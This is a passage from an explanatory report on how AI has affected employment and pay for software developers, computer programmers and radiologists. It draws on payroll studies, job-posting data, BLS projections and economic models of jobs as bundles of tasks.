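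In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accept that other factors caused at least part of the drop before 2024. When they control for changes at each firm, the decline for exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024. The timing agrees with Crane and Soto's finding that the coders' gap opened in mid-2024. In two quite different datasets, a possible AI effect therefore appears about two years after postings began to fall.

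Other explanations account for more of the gap than interest rates do. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation as well shrinks the gap from 18 percent to 9 percent. The data cannot separate two possible reasons for this. Something other than AI, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. The adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the sort of knowledge that colleges teach.

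Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, which doesn't explain the other 17 as easily.

ADP's clients are larger than the average American employer, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with a large government survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percent in the payroll records, but only 2 percent in the survey, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, where most young programmers work, the gap was 23 percent in the payroll records and 21 percent in the survey. The two sources differed mainly in education, health and public administration. The payroll study is therefore a poor guide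 to young Americans in general, but a better one to young people in office jobs.

There is good evidence that employers have been hiring fewer young people for work like programming, and reasonable evidence that AI has been one cause since about 2024. Nobody has yet measured how much of the decline AI caused.

### The rebound in postings

Software postings started to rise again in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research group. By June 2026, US software postings had risen by almost 15 percent, while postings for all jobs had fallen by 7 percent. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their early 2020 level and, by Gergely's figures, at roughly a third of their 2022 peak.

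Programmer job postings rose as AI agents replaced AI assistants, though they should have kept falling if better tools simply replaced programmers. Indeed Hiring Lab calls the timing a coincidence that nobody can ignore, but notes that correlation is not causation. The rise could also be a recovery from a deep slump. The occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026 but generally gained the most in the last of those years, and markets that fall furthest often recover fastest, whatever caused the fall.

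Indeed Hiring Lab attributes 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026 to senior roles, and 37 percent to jobs that mention AI in the title, with some postings in both groups. In a separate analysis in July 2026, it found that senior roles made up 69.3 percent of all software postings early in the year. If both analyses classify jobs the same way, senior roles made up about the same share of the rebound as of the market overall.

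That mix is hard on beginners. Entry-level roles made up only 4.5 percent of software postings, the smallest share of any field on the site. Across all technology jobs, the senior share grew by about 9 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, mostly at the expense of mid-level jobs, while the entry-level share fell by a little over 1 point, a large loss for such a small share. A 15 percent rise in postings may therefore bring very few jobs open to new graduates.

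### More software, more developers

In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) applies his earlier argument about cash machines to software. He counts 2.5 million American software developers in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Their productivity, which he measures as the price-adjusted value of US software output per developer, grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025.

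The evidence covers only three years, and Bessen calls it preliminary. The result also depends on the price index, which is hard to get right for a product that changes as much as software. Still, a rise from 3.9 to 6.0 percent is much smaller than the 30 or 50 percent gains he cites from individual studies. This may be partly because those studies measure how fast people finish particular tasks, and developers also do other work.

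Bessen explains the extra jobs by saying that output grew faster than productivity, at about 9.3 percent a year. He does not say which years this covers, and the answer matters when the figure goes into the employment identity:

- If it covers 2022 to 2025, the number of developers should have grown by 3.1 percent a year (1.093 ÷ 1.060). That makes about 10 percent in three years. But his own count rose by about 19 percent in a little over three years, or roughly 5.5 percent a year.
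- If it covers 2003 to 2025, when productivity rose by 150 percent in total or about 4.3 percent a year, the number should have grown by about 4.8 percent a year over the whole period.

The long period fits better. If productivity grew at 6.0 percent a year and the number of developers at 5.5 percent, software output would need to have grown by almost 12 percent a year since 2022. The 9.3 percent figure is therefore not a suitable measure of demand since ChatGPT.

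Bessen's counts imply that demand for software is elastic. In the simple model where employment changes by a factor of A^(e − 1), with A the growth factor for productivity and e the elasticity of demand, productivity growth of 6 percent a year and employment growth of 5.5 percent a year give an elasticity of about 1.9. This estimate assumes that lower prices caused all the growth in sales, but customers also buy software because it does new things or because their business has grown. The response to price alone could be much weaker.

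Demand may not stay elastic, either. Bessen gives the example of cloth. In the nineteenth century, machines did away with most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but people bought so much more of it that textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had plenty of cloth, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Bessen sees no sign of this in software yet. He also thinks people will still have to design new products and check that they work, at least in the near future.

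### The decline of the "computer programmer"

While software developers multiplied, the official occupation "computer programmer" shrank. Its numbers in the household survey appear in FRED's *Employed full time*, a table on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site that covers full-time employees:

| Year | Computer programmers |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 |
| 2003 | 492,000 |
| 2010 | 429,000 |
| 2022 | 422,000 |
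| 2024 | 325,000 |
| 2025 | 352,000 |

Computer programming lost almost 200,000 jobs in the three years after 2000, too early for AI to be the cause, and employment held fairly steady from 2010 to 2022. The 23 percent fall from 2022 to 2024 is the steepest two-year drop in the series, slightly larger than the one from 2001 to 2003. Some of it may be noise, because the survey reaches few computer programmers, and employment rose by 27,000 the following year.

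Employers had 92,230 computer programmers and 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025, or about 18 developers for each programmer, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The household survey counts nearly four times as many programmers, even though the FRED table leaves out part-time and self-employed workers. About 260,000 people therefore count as computer programmers when they describe their own work but as something else, probably developers in most cases, when their employers describe it. This difference is far larger than the fall since 2022.

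Crane and Soto compared the job descriptions that people wrote on a 2018 census form with the occupations that officials assigned. Many of the people classified as software developers had described their work as "write code", "programming" or even "computer programmer". Crane and Soto also trained a program to recognise descriptions of programming work, and by that measure software developers were among the occupations closest to computer programmers.

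Relabelling could therefore explain the entire fall of 70,000 in computer programmers since 2022. But even if all 70,000 had become developers, they would account for less than a fifth of the growth in developers, which was 400,000 in Bessen's count.

Other coding occupations may have supplied more of the new developers. Crane and Soto's whole group grew by about 1 percent a year after November 2022, or some 180,000 people in three years. If developers alone increased by 400,000, the remaining coding occupations must have lost about 200,000. This figure is rough because the two calculations use the household survey slightly differently. But up to half of the new developers may be people who would previously have counted as web developers, database administrators or something similar.

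The safer estimate of growth in programming jobs is 1 percent a year, because moves between two coding occupations do not change the size of the group. That is still growth, though slower than the 4.9 percent before ChatGPT. Lemire (2026) notes in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that software developers also made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021.

### Pay

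Developers' pay has not collapsed, but it has not soared like radiologists' pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median at $133,080 in May 2024 and $135,980 a year later, a 2.2 percent rise that was about the same as inflation. Crane and Soto also found no break in coders' average pay around 2022.

Computer programmers did worse by the employers' figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that their median pay was $99,700 in May 2023, and the hourly median for May 2025 is equivalent to about $100,400 a year. Prices rose by more than 5 percent in those two years, so their real pay fell. In the household survey, however, median weekly earnings for full-time computer programmers rose from $1,772 in 2022 to $2,043 in 2025, according to FRED. That is a 15 percent increase, well above inflation. Most of it came in 2025, when the number of programmers in the survey also jumped, so a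 change in who answered may explain it.

Average pay can also be misleading when the mix of workers changes. If a company stops hiring juniors, its average salary goes up although nobody gets a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to avoid this by tracking people who stayed at the same firm and, separately, the starting pay of new employees. They found only small differences between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Their records do not include bonuses or shares, which make up much of a senior developer's income at a large technology company.

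The formulas used earlier for radiologists help explain why the two occupations adjusted so differently. Suppose employers want 10 percent fewer workers at any given pay, and cut employment by 0.5 percent when pay rises by 1 percent. If the supply of workers responds as slowly as radiologists' does (a = 0.1), pay falls by 17 percent and employment by under 2 percent. If people can move in and out of the occupation easily (a = 2), pay falls by only 4 percent and employment by 8 percent. Programmers need no licence or residency, so a drop in demand should mainly affect employment. Steady pay is therefore weaker evidence of healthy demand for programmers than rising pay is for radiologists.

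### New graduates

Recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering have an unemployment rate of about 7.1 percent, according to the Associated Press article *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026). Graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have a job. One computer science student at Tulane University sent hundreds of applications, most of them unanswered, before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote the use of AI.

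The Associated Press attributes part of the high unemployment rate to the huge numbers of students who enrolled during the coding boom. A student who chose the subject in 2021, when companies were hiring at record speed, graduated in 2025, when job postings were a third below their pre-pandemic level. Unemployment among these graduates would have risen even if AI had not reduced the need for junior programmers.

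Colleges are experimenting with business-specific internships and adding training in AI tools. According to the Associated Press, colleges say most graduates eventually find jobs, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help figuring out what to do with AI, rather than at technology giants.

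## 2025 and 2026: economic models of jobs as bundles of tasks

By 2025, radiologists' pay was rising although AI could read many kinds of scan, and young programmers were finding fewer jobs while experienced ones were not. The difference between a task and a job explains why neither occupation disappeared, but not why radiologists did better than programmers or why new programmers did worse than experienced ones. Several groups of economists have built models that try to predict such differences from the way a job's tasks fit together.

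### Displacement and new tasks

Many of these models build on work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose 2019 paper Gans summarises in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. They use "displacement" for the work people lose when machines take over some of their tasks. Cheaper production can raise sales, which creates more work in the tasks people still do. Innovation also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which they call reinstatement. The 2003 model of routine work by Autor, Levy and Murnane did not include such new tasks.

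In the simplest version, the three effects fit into one line:

total wages = sales × people's share of the tasks

Suppose a business has sales of $100 million a year and people do 80 percent of the tasks, weighted by cost, so wages come to $80 million. If machines take over a quarter of the people's tasks, people's share drops to 60 percent, and sales would have to rise by a third to bring wages back to $80 million. If new tasks raise people's share to 70 percent, sales need to rise by only 14 percent.

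About 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to an estimate cited in Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). New work also tends to pay a premium because few people have the expertise for it, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* But it often goes to people other than those who lost their old jobs. Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers displaced by machines rarely became programmers.

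In radiology, displacement has been small because a doctor still has to read every scan, and demand for scans has grown a lot. Radiologists also have new tasks, such as testing software on their own hospital's patients and dealing with its false alarms. In software, displacement has been much larger, but developers now also instruct agents and review their code, and software sales have kept growing. This account fits both occupations, but it would also have fitted if both had collapsed, because nobody knew beforehand how large the effects of displacement, new tasks and growing demand would be.

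The framework also treats tasks as separable. In *Tasks at Work* (2026), craft workers, low-skill workers, robots, or people using computerised equipment could do the assembly in a factory, and the available technology determines who does. This assumption suits an assembly line, but if AI takes over reading scans, a radiologist may not be able to sell the remaining tasks separately.

### Weak and strong bundles

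In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that labour markets price whole jobs. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one of them or do that task alone while the worker does only the other. The outcome depends on the cost of separating the tasks. A job is a weak bundle if this cost is low and a strong bundle if it is high.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a service takes a worker an hour, half of it on a task that AI can do. If AI assists, that half takes 15 minutes and the whole service takes 45. If AI does the task alone, the worker spends 30 minutes on the rest, plus some time finding out what the AI did and sorting out anything it missed. The employer splits the job, giving the task entirely to AI, only if this extra time is under 15 minutes. If it takes 25 minutes, the service needs 55 minutes of human work, so the employer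 keeps one person on both tasks.

AI must also be good enough to work alone. In a July 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano compared AI that assists a worker to cruise control and AI that works alone to a self-driving car. He argued that workers have more to fear from having their jobs split up than from automation, because the "shells of jobs" left over are easy for other people to do, which drives down pay.

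A strong bundle keeps a person in the job, but it does not guarantee that the number of jobs stays the same. In the example, assistance alone cuts the time per service from 60 minutes to 45, so an employer with no extra customers needs 25 percent fewer workers. Splitting the job would cut the number by 42 percent, even though it adds 5 minutes per service. Bundling therefore reduces the job losses, and demand has to grow to offset the rest. In Garicano and colleagues' model, AI reduces the need for workers only if demand is inelastic enough, even when the bundle is weak.

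*The task is not the job*, in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, describes what makes a bundle strong. One cause is that an employer often cannot predict which tasks a customer will need. For example, a routine call to a help line can turn into a complicated dispute about an account. A manager at a Chinese customer service company that had used AI for two years told Wu that switching between AI and people would cost too much.

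Another cause is that doing one task can make a worker better at another. Garicano's example is a radiologist who reads a scan better after talking to the patient and reviewing the clinical record. The last cause is that clients and regulators want one person to answer for the whole result, because it is hard to tell who caused a mistake when several contributors produce something together. Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* also lists context that a worker needs for all of the tasks.

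Garicano contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent probability of automation and the clerks 98 percent. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 5 percent through 2034 and the number of clerks to fall by 6 percent. An accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and can be held legally responsible if it is wrong. The clerks' work of recording transactions is easier to separate from other tasks.

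Most of travel agents' work was weakly bundled, and their employment is more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. Those who stayed moved into planning expensive trips. Weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025, so an occupation can lose most of its jobs while relative pay in the remaining ones rises.

Garicano classes radiology as a strong bundle because radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. That AI Thing's *weekend ai reads for 2026-04-17* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* article that classes the jobs of software contractors and junior developers as weak bundles, since they mostly write code to someone else's specification. A senior developer who decides what to build and remembers why the old system works as it does would have a stronger bundle.

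The software evidence fits this well. Employment in jobs exposed to AI fell among young workers but not older ones, and the losses were largest where people hand whole tasks to Claude, as the theory predicts for tasks that are easy to separate from the rest of a job. Employment in the official occupation "computer programmer" also fell, although that decline began long before AI could write code.

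The radiology evidence supports Garicano's prediction better than his explanation. Langlotz estimates that radiologists spend almost no time with patients, and those who read remotely may see none, so conversations with patients cannot improve many readings. Agarwal and colleagues found that clinical history made radiologists more accurate, but the radiologists got it as a written record, which software could also read. Reading images therefore seems fairly easy to separate from the rest of the job.

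Law and liability therefore probably do more than the tasks themselves to keep the radiologist's job intact. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (Ben_West, 2025) lists reasons why other occupations should not take comfort from radiology, starting with the legal bar on replacing a radiologist with AI. Garicano's theory is consistent with this because it counts one person's liability as a reason that a bundle of tasks is strong. But liability is a less permanent reason than a doctor's knowledge of the patient's record, because a legislature can change liability rules.

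A hospital could also divide patients between AI and radiologists instead of dividing the work on each scan. Two researchers quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* suggest this as one of three options, with AI handling some cases alone, radiologists handling others, and the two sharing the rest. This matches Agarwal and colleagues' calculation that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI. One drawback is that it is hard to know in advance which patients will be complicated, but the Swedish screening trial successfully sorted mammograms by risk before anyone read them.

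### The O-ring model

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. As The Scaffold's *the work that remains* explains, Kremer multiplied the qualities of the parts instead of adding them because in many kinds of work, one bad part ruins the whole. If a worker does each of a job's ten tasks at 95 percent of perfect quality, the result is worth about 60 percent of a perfect one (0.95¹⁰). If the quality of one task drops to 50 percent, the result drops to about 32 percent.

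*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. For example, suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has six hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. A free machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 2, which is what the worker achieves by spending two hours on each.

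| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| One | 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
| Two | 6 | 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 |
| All three | – | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

The machine is no better than the worker at any of the three tasks, yet using it for two of them triples the value of the result. Using it for the remaining task as well would undo the gain. The job would get the highest possible exposure score because all three tasks are exposed, but an employer who uses the machine for only two would have good reason to pay the worker more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

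The value of automating each task also depends on which tasks the machine already does. In the example, using the machine for one task is worthwhile if its quality is above 0.89, less than half of what the worker achieves. The minimum quality rises to 1.5 for a second task and to 6 for the third, where the machine has to beat a person who spends the whole day on that task. Gans adds that employers may adopt several tools at once for this reason, so change can be abrupt.

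Rising pay is therefore a poor sign that a job is safe. As the machine's quality rises from 2 to just under 6, the worker's result becomes more valuable, but once it passes 6, the employer no longer needs the worker. Gans is more cautious about the period just before that point, because an employer who could credibly replace the worker can bargain harder over pay.

Gans's example from medicine is a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on diagnoses that combine several kinds of evidence. That could happen, but there is little sign that it has caused the rise in radiologists' pay, which the shortage of radiologists explains better. Most British departments that use AI to help interpret images report no change in workload, so their radiologists have gained little time for other work.

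AI has freed far more time for programmers, and the evidence on them is mixed. OpenAI's researchers find that the tasks hardest to automate take up more of their effort, as the model implies. But in Faros AI's data, bugs per developer and incidents per change rose along with output, which suggests that many teams used the freed time to produce more code rather than to work more carefully. Employers who want quantity may get little of the improvement in the example.

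A related model, in *Workflows and Automation*, gives another reason to expect a delay. In this model, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a related group has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks has a larger effect. If radiologists need to read easy scans to recognise what is unusual in difficult ones, hospitals would gain little by automating only the easy ones. Small effects so far would then be weak evidence about the effects of better software.

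### What happens to expertise

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, ask whether machines take over the hard tasks in a job or the easy ones. They compare two occupations that computers changed a great deal. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and inventory clerks checked stock, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Both did plenty of routine work that software could take over.

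| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their average real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their average real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Software took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work and left them to resolve discrepancies and solve problems. It took over the harder part of inventory clerks' work, such as calculating prices, and left them with counting and stocking shelves. Many more people could do the remaining inventory work, so employment in that job grew and pay fell.

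In Autor and Thompson's model, anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, and a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines don't do. If 80 percent of workers can do one task in a job, 50 percent can do another, and 20 percent can do the third, only 20 percent qualify for the job. If a machine takes over the hardest task, half of all workers qualify, and the extra competition lowers pay.

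If the machine takes over the easiest task instead, the same 20 percent still qualify. They become more productive, which can raise their pay, but the rule alone does not explain why fewer people could enter the job. That would happen only if the job gained harder tasks or if some people in it had been doing only the easy ones. The second may have been true of accounting clerks, since an office could employ one person mainly to file and another to solve problems.

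To test the idea without judging each task themselves, Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in official task descriptions. They counted a description as more expert if it contained words that are rare in ordinary English and used mostly in one field, such as engineering or plumbing. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. Across 303 occupations, a rise of one standard deviation in required expertise went with an 18 percent rise in pay. Employment fell where required expertise rose, and vice versa.

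This supports the pattern over a long period, but the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason: software made each clerk more productive, and businesses did not need much more accounting. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that demand is elastic, though they acknowledge the alternative. The order in which tasks are automated can also change. Amazon's software first took over the thinking in warehouse jobs, and its robots may now take over the physical work and leave fewer, more technical jobs.

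Autor and Thompson expect AI to have opposite effects on senior and junior software engineers. It takes over a senior engineer's easier work, such as writing standard code and looking up syntax, and leaves design. For junior engineers, it takes over writing working code, which was their expert task. Autor and Thompson predict lower pay for beginners and possibly more of them, because people who know what they want to build could enter the occupation without deep technical skill.

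Neither prediction about beginners has come true so far. Employment of young developers has fallen, and pay for new hires in exposed jobs has moved much like pay elsewhere. The predicted newcomers may be working under other job titles. For example, an accountant who builds a reporting tool with ChatGPT is still counted as an accountant. Employers may also find that too little of the junior job is left to justify hiring someone, as in a weak bundle.

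Causes outside the model could also contribute. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, mentions that remote work slows learning on the job, which makes young workers less valuable to an employer regardless of what AI can do.

Autor and Thompson predict that doctors' pay may fall once AI can make complex diagnoses, because nurse practitioners and physician assistants could then do work that was reserved for specialists. Radiologists' pay has risen, but this does not refute the prediction. Medicare requires a licensed doctor to make the final reading, which keeps other people out however easy software makes the work.

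Radiology also already has residencies, which Autor and Thompson suggest, along with apprenticeships, as a way for software beginners to learn outside an ordinary job. They point out that firms cannot all hire only people who gained their experience elsewhere. Radiology residencies have a set number of places, while software graduates usually depend on employers who want beginners' work done, and AI now does much of that work.

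### Redrawing the boundaries

When machines take over some of a job's tasks, employers can also regroup the remaining tasks into different jobs. Gans describes two ways a hospital could reorganise the remaining work if AI reads its images. It could have one clinician handle consultations and supervise the software, or it could hire a specialist to supervise the software. The first option suits people with broad skills, and the second suits people who are very good at one thing.

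*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models when automation is likely to split a job and when it is likely to widen one. Giving an expert easy tasks wastes highly paid time, but giving them to someone else means that person has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. A machine with standard inputs and outputs tends to split a job, because anyone can connect it to the next step. A machine that needs its operator's knowledge of the case tends to widen the job. Gans also shows that the most expert job can survive while the less expert job of doing the automated task disappears. Senior and junior developers may be an example.

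*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) adds the order of steps to the task model. A person who uses AI for several steps in a row can check just the final result instead of every step. Suppose there are three steps, AI succeeds at each 90 percent of the time, and a check takes ten minutes. Checking every step and repeating the failures takes about 33 minutes on average. Checking only the end, and repeating all three steps after a failure, takes about 14. If AI succeeded only half the time, checking every step would take 60 minutes and checking only the end would take 80, because most complete runs would fail. Checking only the end becomes faster when the success rate passes about 58 percent, so a small improvement in AI can cause a large reorganisation of work.

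To test this, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of AI exposure with records of Claude use and had a GPT model estimate the order in which workers in each occupation do their tasks. The steps that people gave to AI tended to be consecutive. Among occupations with equal exposure, those whose exposed steps were scattered used AI for fewer of those steps. This evidence depends on the GPT model's ordering, which may be wrong for many occupations.

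The theory is consistent with programmers having adopted AI faster than radiologists. A coding agent can take many steps before anyone has to check its work, but a radiologist has to check the report on each scan, so the chain of automated steps ends there.

Employers can also merge jobs. A later version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models the cost of a job as its total skill requirement multiplied by its total hours. Broad jobs are therefore expensive, because the worker is paid for every skill even while using only one. For example, an analyst designs a program (skill 2, two hours) and a programmer writes it (skill 3, six hours). Handing over the design takes each of them two hours. AI then reduces the coding to one hour of instructing and checking at skill 1.

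| | Two jobs | One job |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 × (2 + 2) + 3 × (6 + 2) = 32 | (2 + 3) × (2 + 6) = 40 |
| With AI | 2 × (2 + 2) + 1 × (1 + 2) = 11 | (2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 9 |

Before AI, an employer saves money by having one person design and another code, but with AI it becomes cheaper for the designer to do both. If jobs merged this way, the number of computer programmers should fall and the number of software developers, who both design and code, should rise. The official figures show roughly this pattern, but they would also show it if employers had merely changed people's job titles.

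Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, look at differences between people with the same job. Suppose an office job is half processing documents and half dealing with customers. One worker scores 120 on documents and 80 on customers, and a colleague scores the reverse, so both average 100 and earn the same. If AI takes over the documents, the first worker's value in that job falls to 80 and the second's rises to 120. Their average is still 100, but the first worker will probably look for other work.

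Freund and Mann estimate such skills from American survey data and project the effects of language models. In their projections, workers who specialise in processing information leave the most exposed occupations and lose pay, while those who are good with customers or at coordinating others stay and gain. Some of the largest gains go to people who move into these occupations because their weakness no longer matters. The projections hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so they leave out changes in demand. They suggest that software developers hired for fast, accurate coding have more to lose than colleagues who are good at working out what a customer needs. Data from the payroll studies can't be used to check this, because they include age and occupation but not what each person does best.

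### Measuring a bundle before the outcome is known

These models came too late to help anyone choosing a career in 2016. To be useful then, they would have needed a way to classify a job before AI changed it. Garicano said in July 2026 that economists lack good research on which bundles will survive. His newsletter, the summary of his talk and press accounts of the paper give slightly different lists of what makes a bundle strong. Without a fixed list and a score for each item, it is easy to call a job strong just because it survived.

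One possible test of whether a task can be separated from a job is whether customers already buy it separately. Hospitals were paying outside companies to read scans, and businesses were buying pieces of code from freelancers, before AI could do either well. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) uses postings on an online marketplace to study how clients group freelance work. Reading scans and writing code both look easy to separate by this test, so it would have predicted the same outcome for radiologists and junior developers. But the test doesn't account for the rule that the outside reader must be a doctor. A useful measure would have to record the cost of splitting off a task separately from whether the law lets software do it.

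It is easier to calculate in advance how scattered the exposed steps are and how much expertise the task descriptions involve. But the first measure predicts how much people will use AI, not how many will be employed. The second requires a correct guess about which tasks AI will take over, and in 2003 the best available guess was that medical diagnosis would stay with people.

A list of tasks may also leave out important parts of a job. In a comment quoted by Willison in 2025, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that he knew of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, yet their number was growing. He suggested that the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks might be incomplete. He thought few people would accept that a machine could do their own job by doing each task on a list, though they readily believe it of other people's jobs. His claim about AI's superiority is too broad,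 since 22 percent of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were at least as accurate as the AI on chest X-rays. But legal responsibility for a report supports his suggestion, because it appears on no list of tasks and still keeps a person employed.

A change in the law would help separate the explanations. Suppose New York let hospitals use AI alone to clear low-risk mammograms. If radiologists' other work made them much better at reading these images, hospitals that stopped using them would miss more cancers and have reason to go back. If only the law kept radiologists reading these images, hospitals would stop using them for this and see little difference. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone did nearly as well as two radiologists, which suggests the law is the main obstacle for this kind of scan. Chest CT could turn out differently, because the reader has to weigh many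 possible findings against what is already known about the patient.

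## Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026, and what they assume

Economists built most models of task bundles after they knew how radiologists and programmers had fared, but forecasters have to make predictions before they know the outcome. Since 2025, forecasts for office work have ranged from slow growth to mass unemployment within five years. Hinton's mistake was to infer from one task, reading images, how many radiologists a country should train. Some of the newer forecasts rely on a similar inference, while the official ones may underestimate job losses.

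### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in about 800 occupations ten years ahead and revises the figures every year. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), published on 27 August, total employment grows by 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, and employment in computer and mathematical occupations by 7.3 percent. Software developers and testers together grow by 10 percent, from 1,905,400 to 2,090,800. The bureau expects companies to need more software for AI, robotics and internet-connected products, and to spend more on protecting their networks.

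Employment in the official occupation "computer programmer" is projected to fall 7.3 percent over the same decade, according to WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*. WageDex is a private site that republishes the Bureau's tables, and its figures for developers match the Bureau's.

Two earlier rounds, one from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2022 to 2032 and one in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), show how far its view has moved:

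| Projected change over ten years | 2022–32 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +25.7% | +15.8% | +10.2% |
| Computer programmers | −11.2% | −6% | −7.3% |
| All occupations | +2.8% | +3.1% | +3.5% |

The Bureau has cut its projected growth rate for developers by more than half over three rounds of projections, while its outlook for the whole economy has improved slightly. It projected 2.0 million developers in 2032 in the first round and now projects 1.89 million in 2035.

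When the Bureau cut its first projection, the number of developers had grown slightly faster than projected. It rose from about 1.59 million in 2022 to 1.72 million in 2025, or 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 2.3 percent that the first projection implied. But growth between 2024 and 2025 was only about 1.4 percent. The new projection implies growth of 1 percent a year, the same rate that Crane and Soto found for coder employment since ChatGPT's release.

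The projected fall in computer programmer jobs is small compared with the 23 percent drop in the household survey between 2022 and 2024. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a 10 percent decline for 2023 to 2033, it said that companies were using AI and other technology to automate repetitive programming tasks, and that software developers were taking over some of the more skilled ones. The shift to developers moves work from one official category to another without reducing the total.

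For radiologists, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* projects growth of about 3 percent, from 28,200 in 2024 to 29,000 in 2034. That matches the projection for all occupations but is lower than the 5 percent given earlier for the same decade. The two projections by Christensen and colleagues are higher, implying growth of roughly 7 to 11 percent in ten years. Population change alone should raise the number of scans by 5 to 8 percent in a decade, so on the Bureau's figures each radiologist would have to read more scans than now, even if the number of scans per patient did not rise.

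### How the Bureau allows for AI

To project employment, the Bureau of Labor Statistics starts with the size of the labour force and the economy, works out how much each industry will produce and how many people it will employ, and then divides those people among occupations. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau assumes that productivity and technology will advance about as they have in the past. Its staff research new technologies but adjust the figures for an occupation only where they find convincing evidence of a change.

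The Bureau defends the assumption by arguing that employers take time to fit new technology into their work. It also concedes that AI could advance faster than before, and it says that its projections describe what would happen under stated assumptions and are not forecasts. So the Bureau does not conclude that an occupation will shrink just because AI can do one of its tasks. But its method relies on past trends, so its projections will be late to reflect a break in those trends.

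The projection for developers is sensitive to that assumption. If their productivity grows by 3.9 percent a year, Bessen's estimate for 2003 to 2022, the Bureau's projected employment growth of 1 percent a year implies that software output grows by about 4.9 percent a year. If productivity instead grows by 6 percent a year, Bessen's estimate for 2022 to 2025, and output growth stays the same, employment falls by about 1 percent a year, and the projected 10 percent gain becomes a 10 percent loss. Output would probably grow faster too, since cheaper software sells better, but nobody knows whether it would grow fast enough to keep employment from falling.

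With this round, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also began to sort occupations into four groups by their exposure to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five outside measures, including the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and records of what people ask Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The Bureau warns against reading a "very high" rating as a forecast of job losses or lower pay. Three of the five measures assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and all five treat an occupation's tasks as independent, an assumption the bundle models reject.

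Exposure scores have a poor record as forecasts of employment. The economist Gad Levanon compared two widely used sets with changes in employment up to 2025. In one set, managers, analysts and lawyers are among the occupations most at risk, yet employment growth sped up in much of professional and managerial work, while clerical and sales jobs fell sharply. One of the two sets had a correlation of +0.28 with employment growth, so the more exposed occupations tended to grow slightly faster.

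### Half of entry-level office jobs

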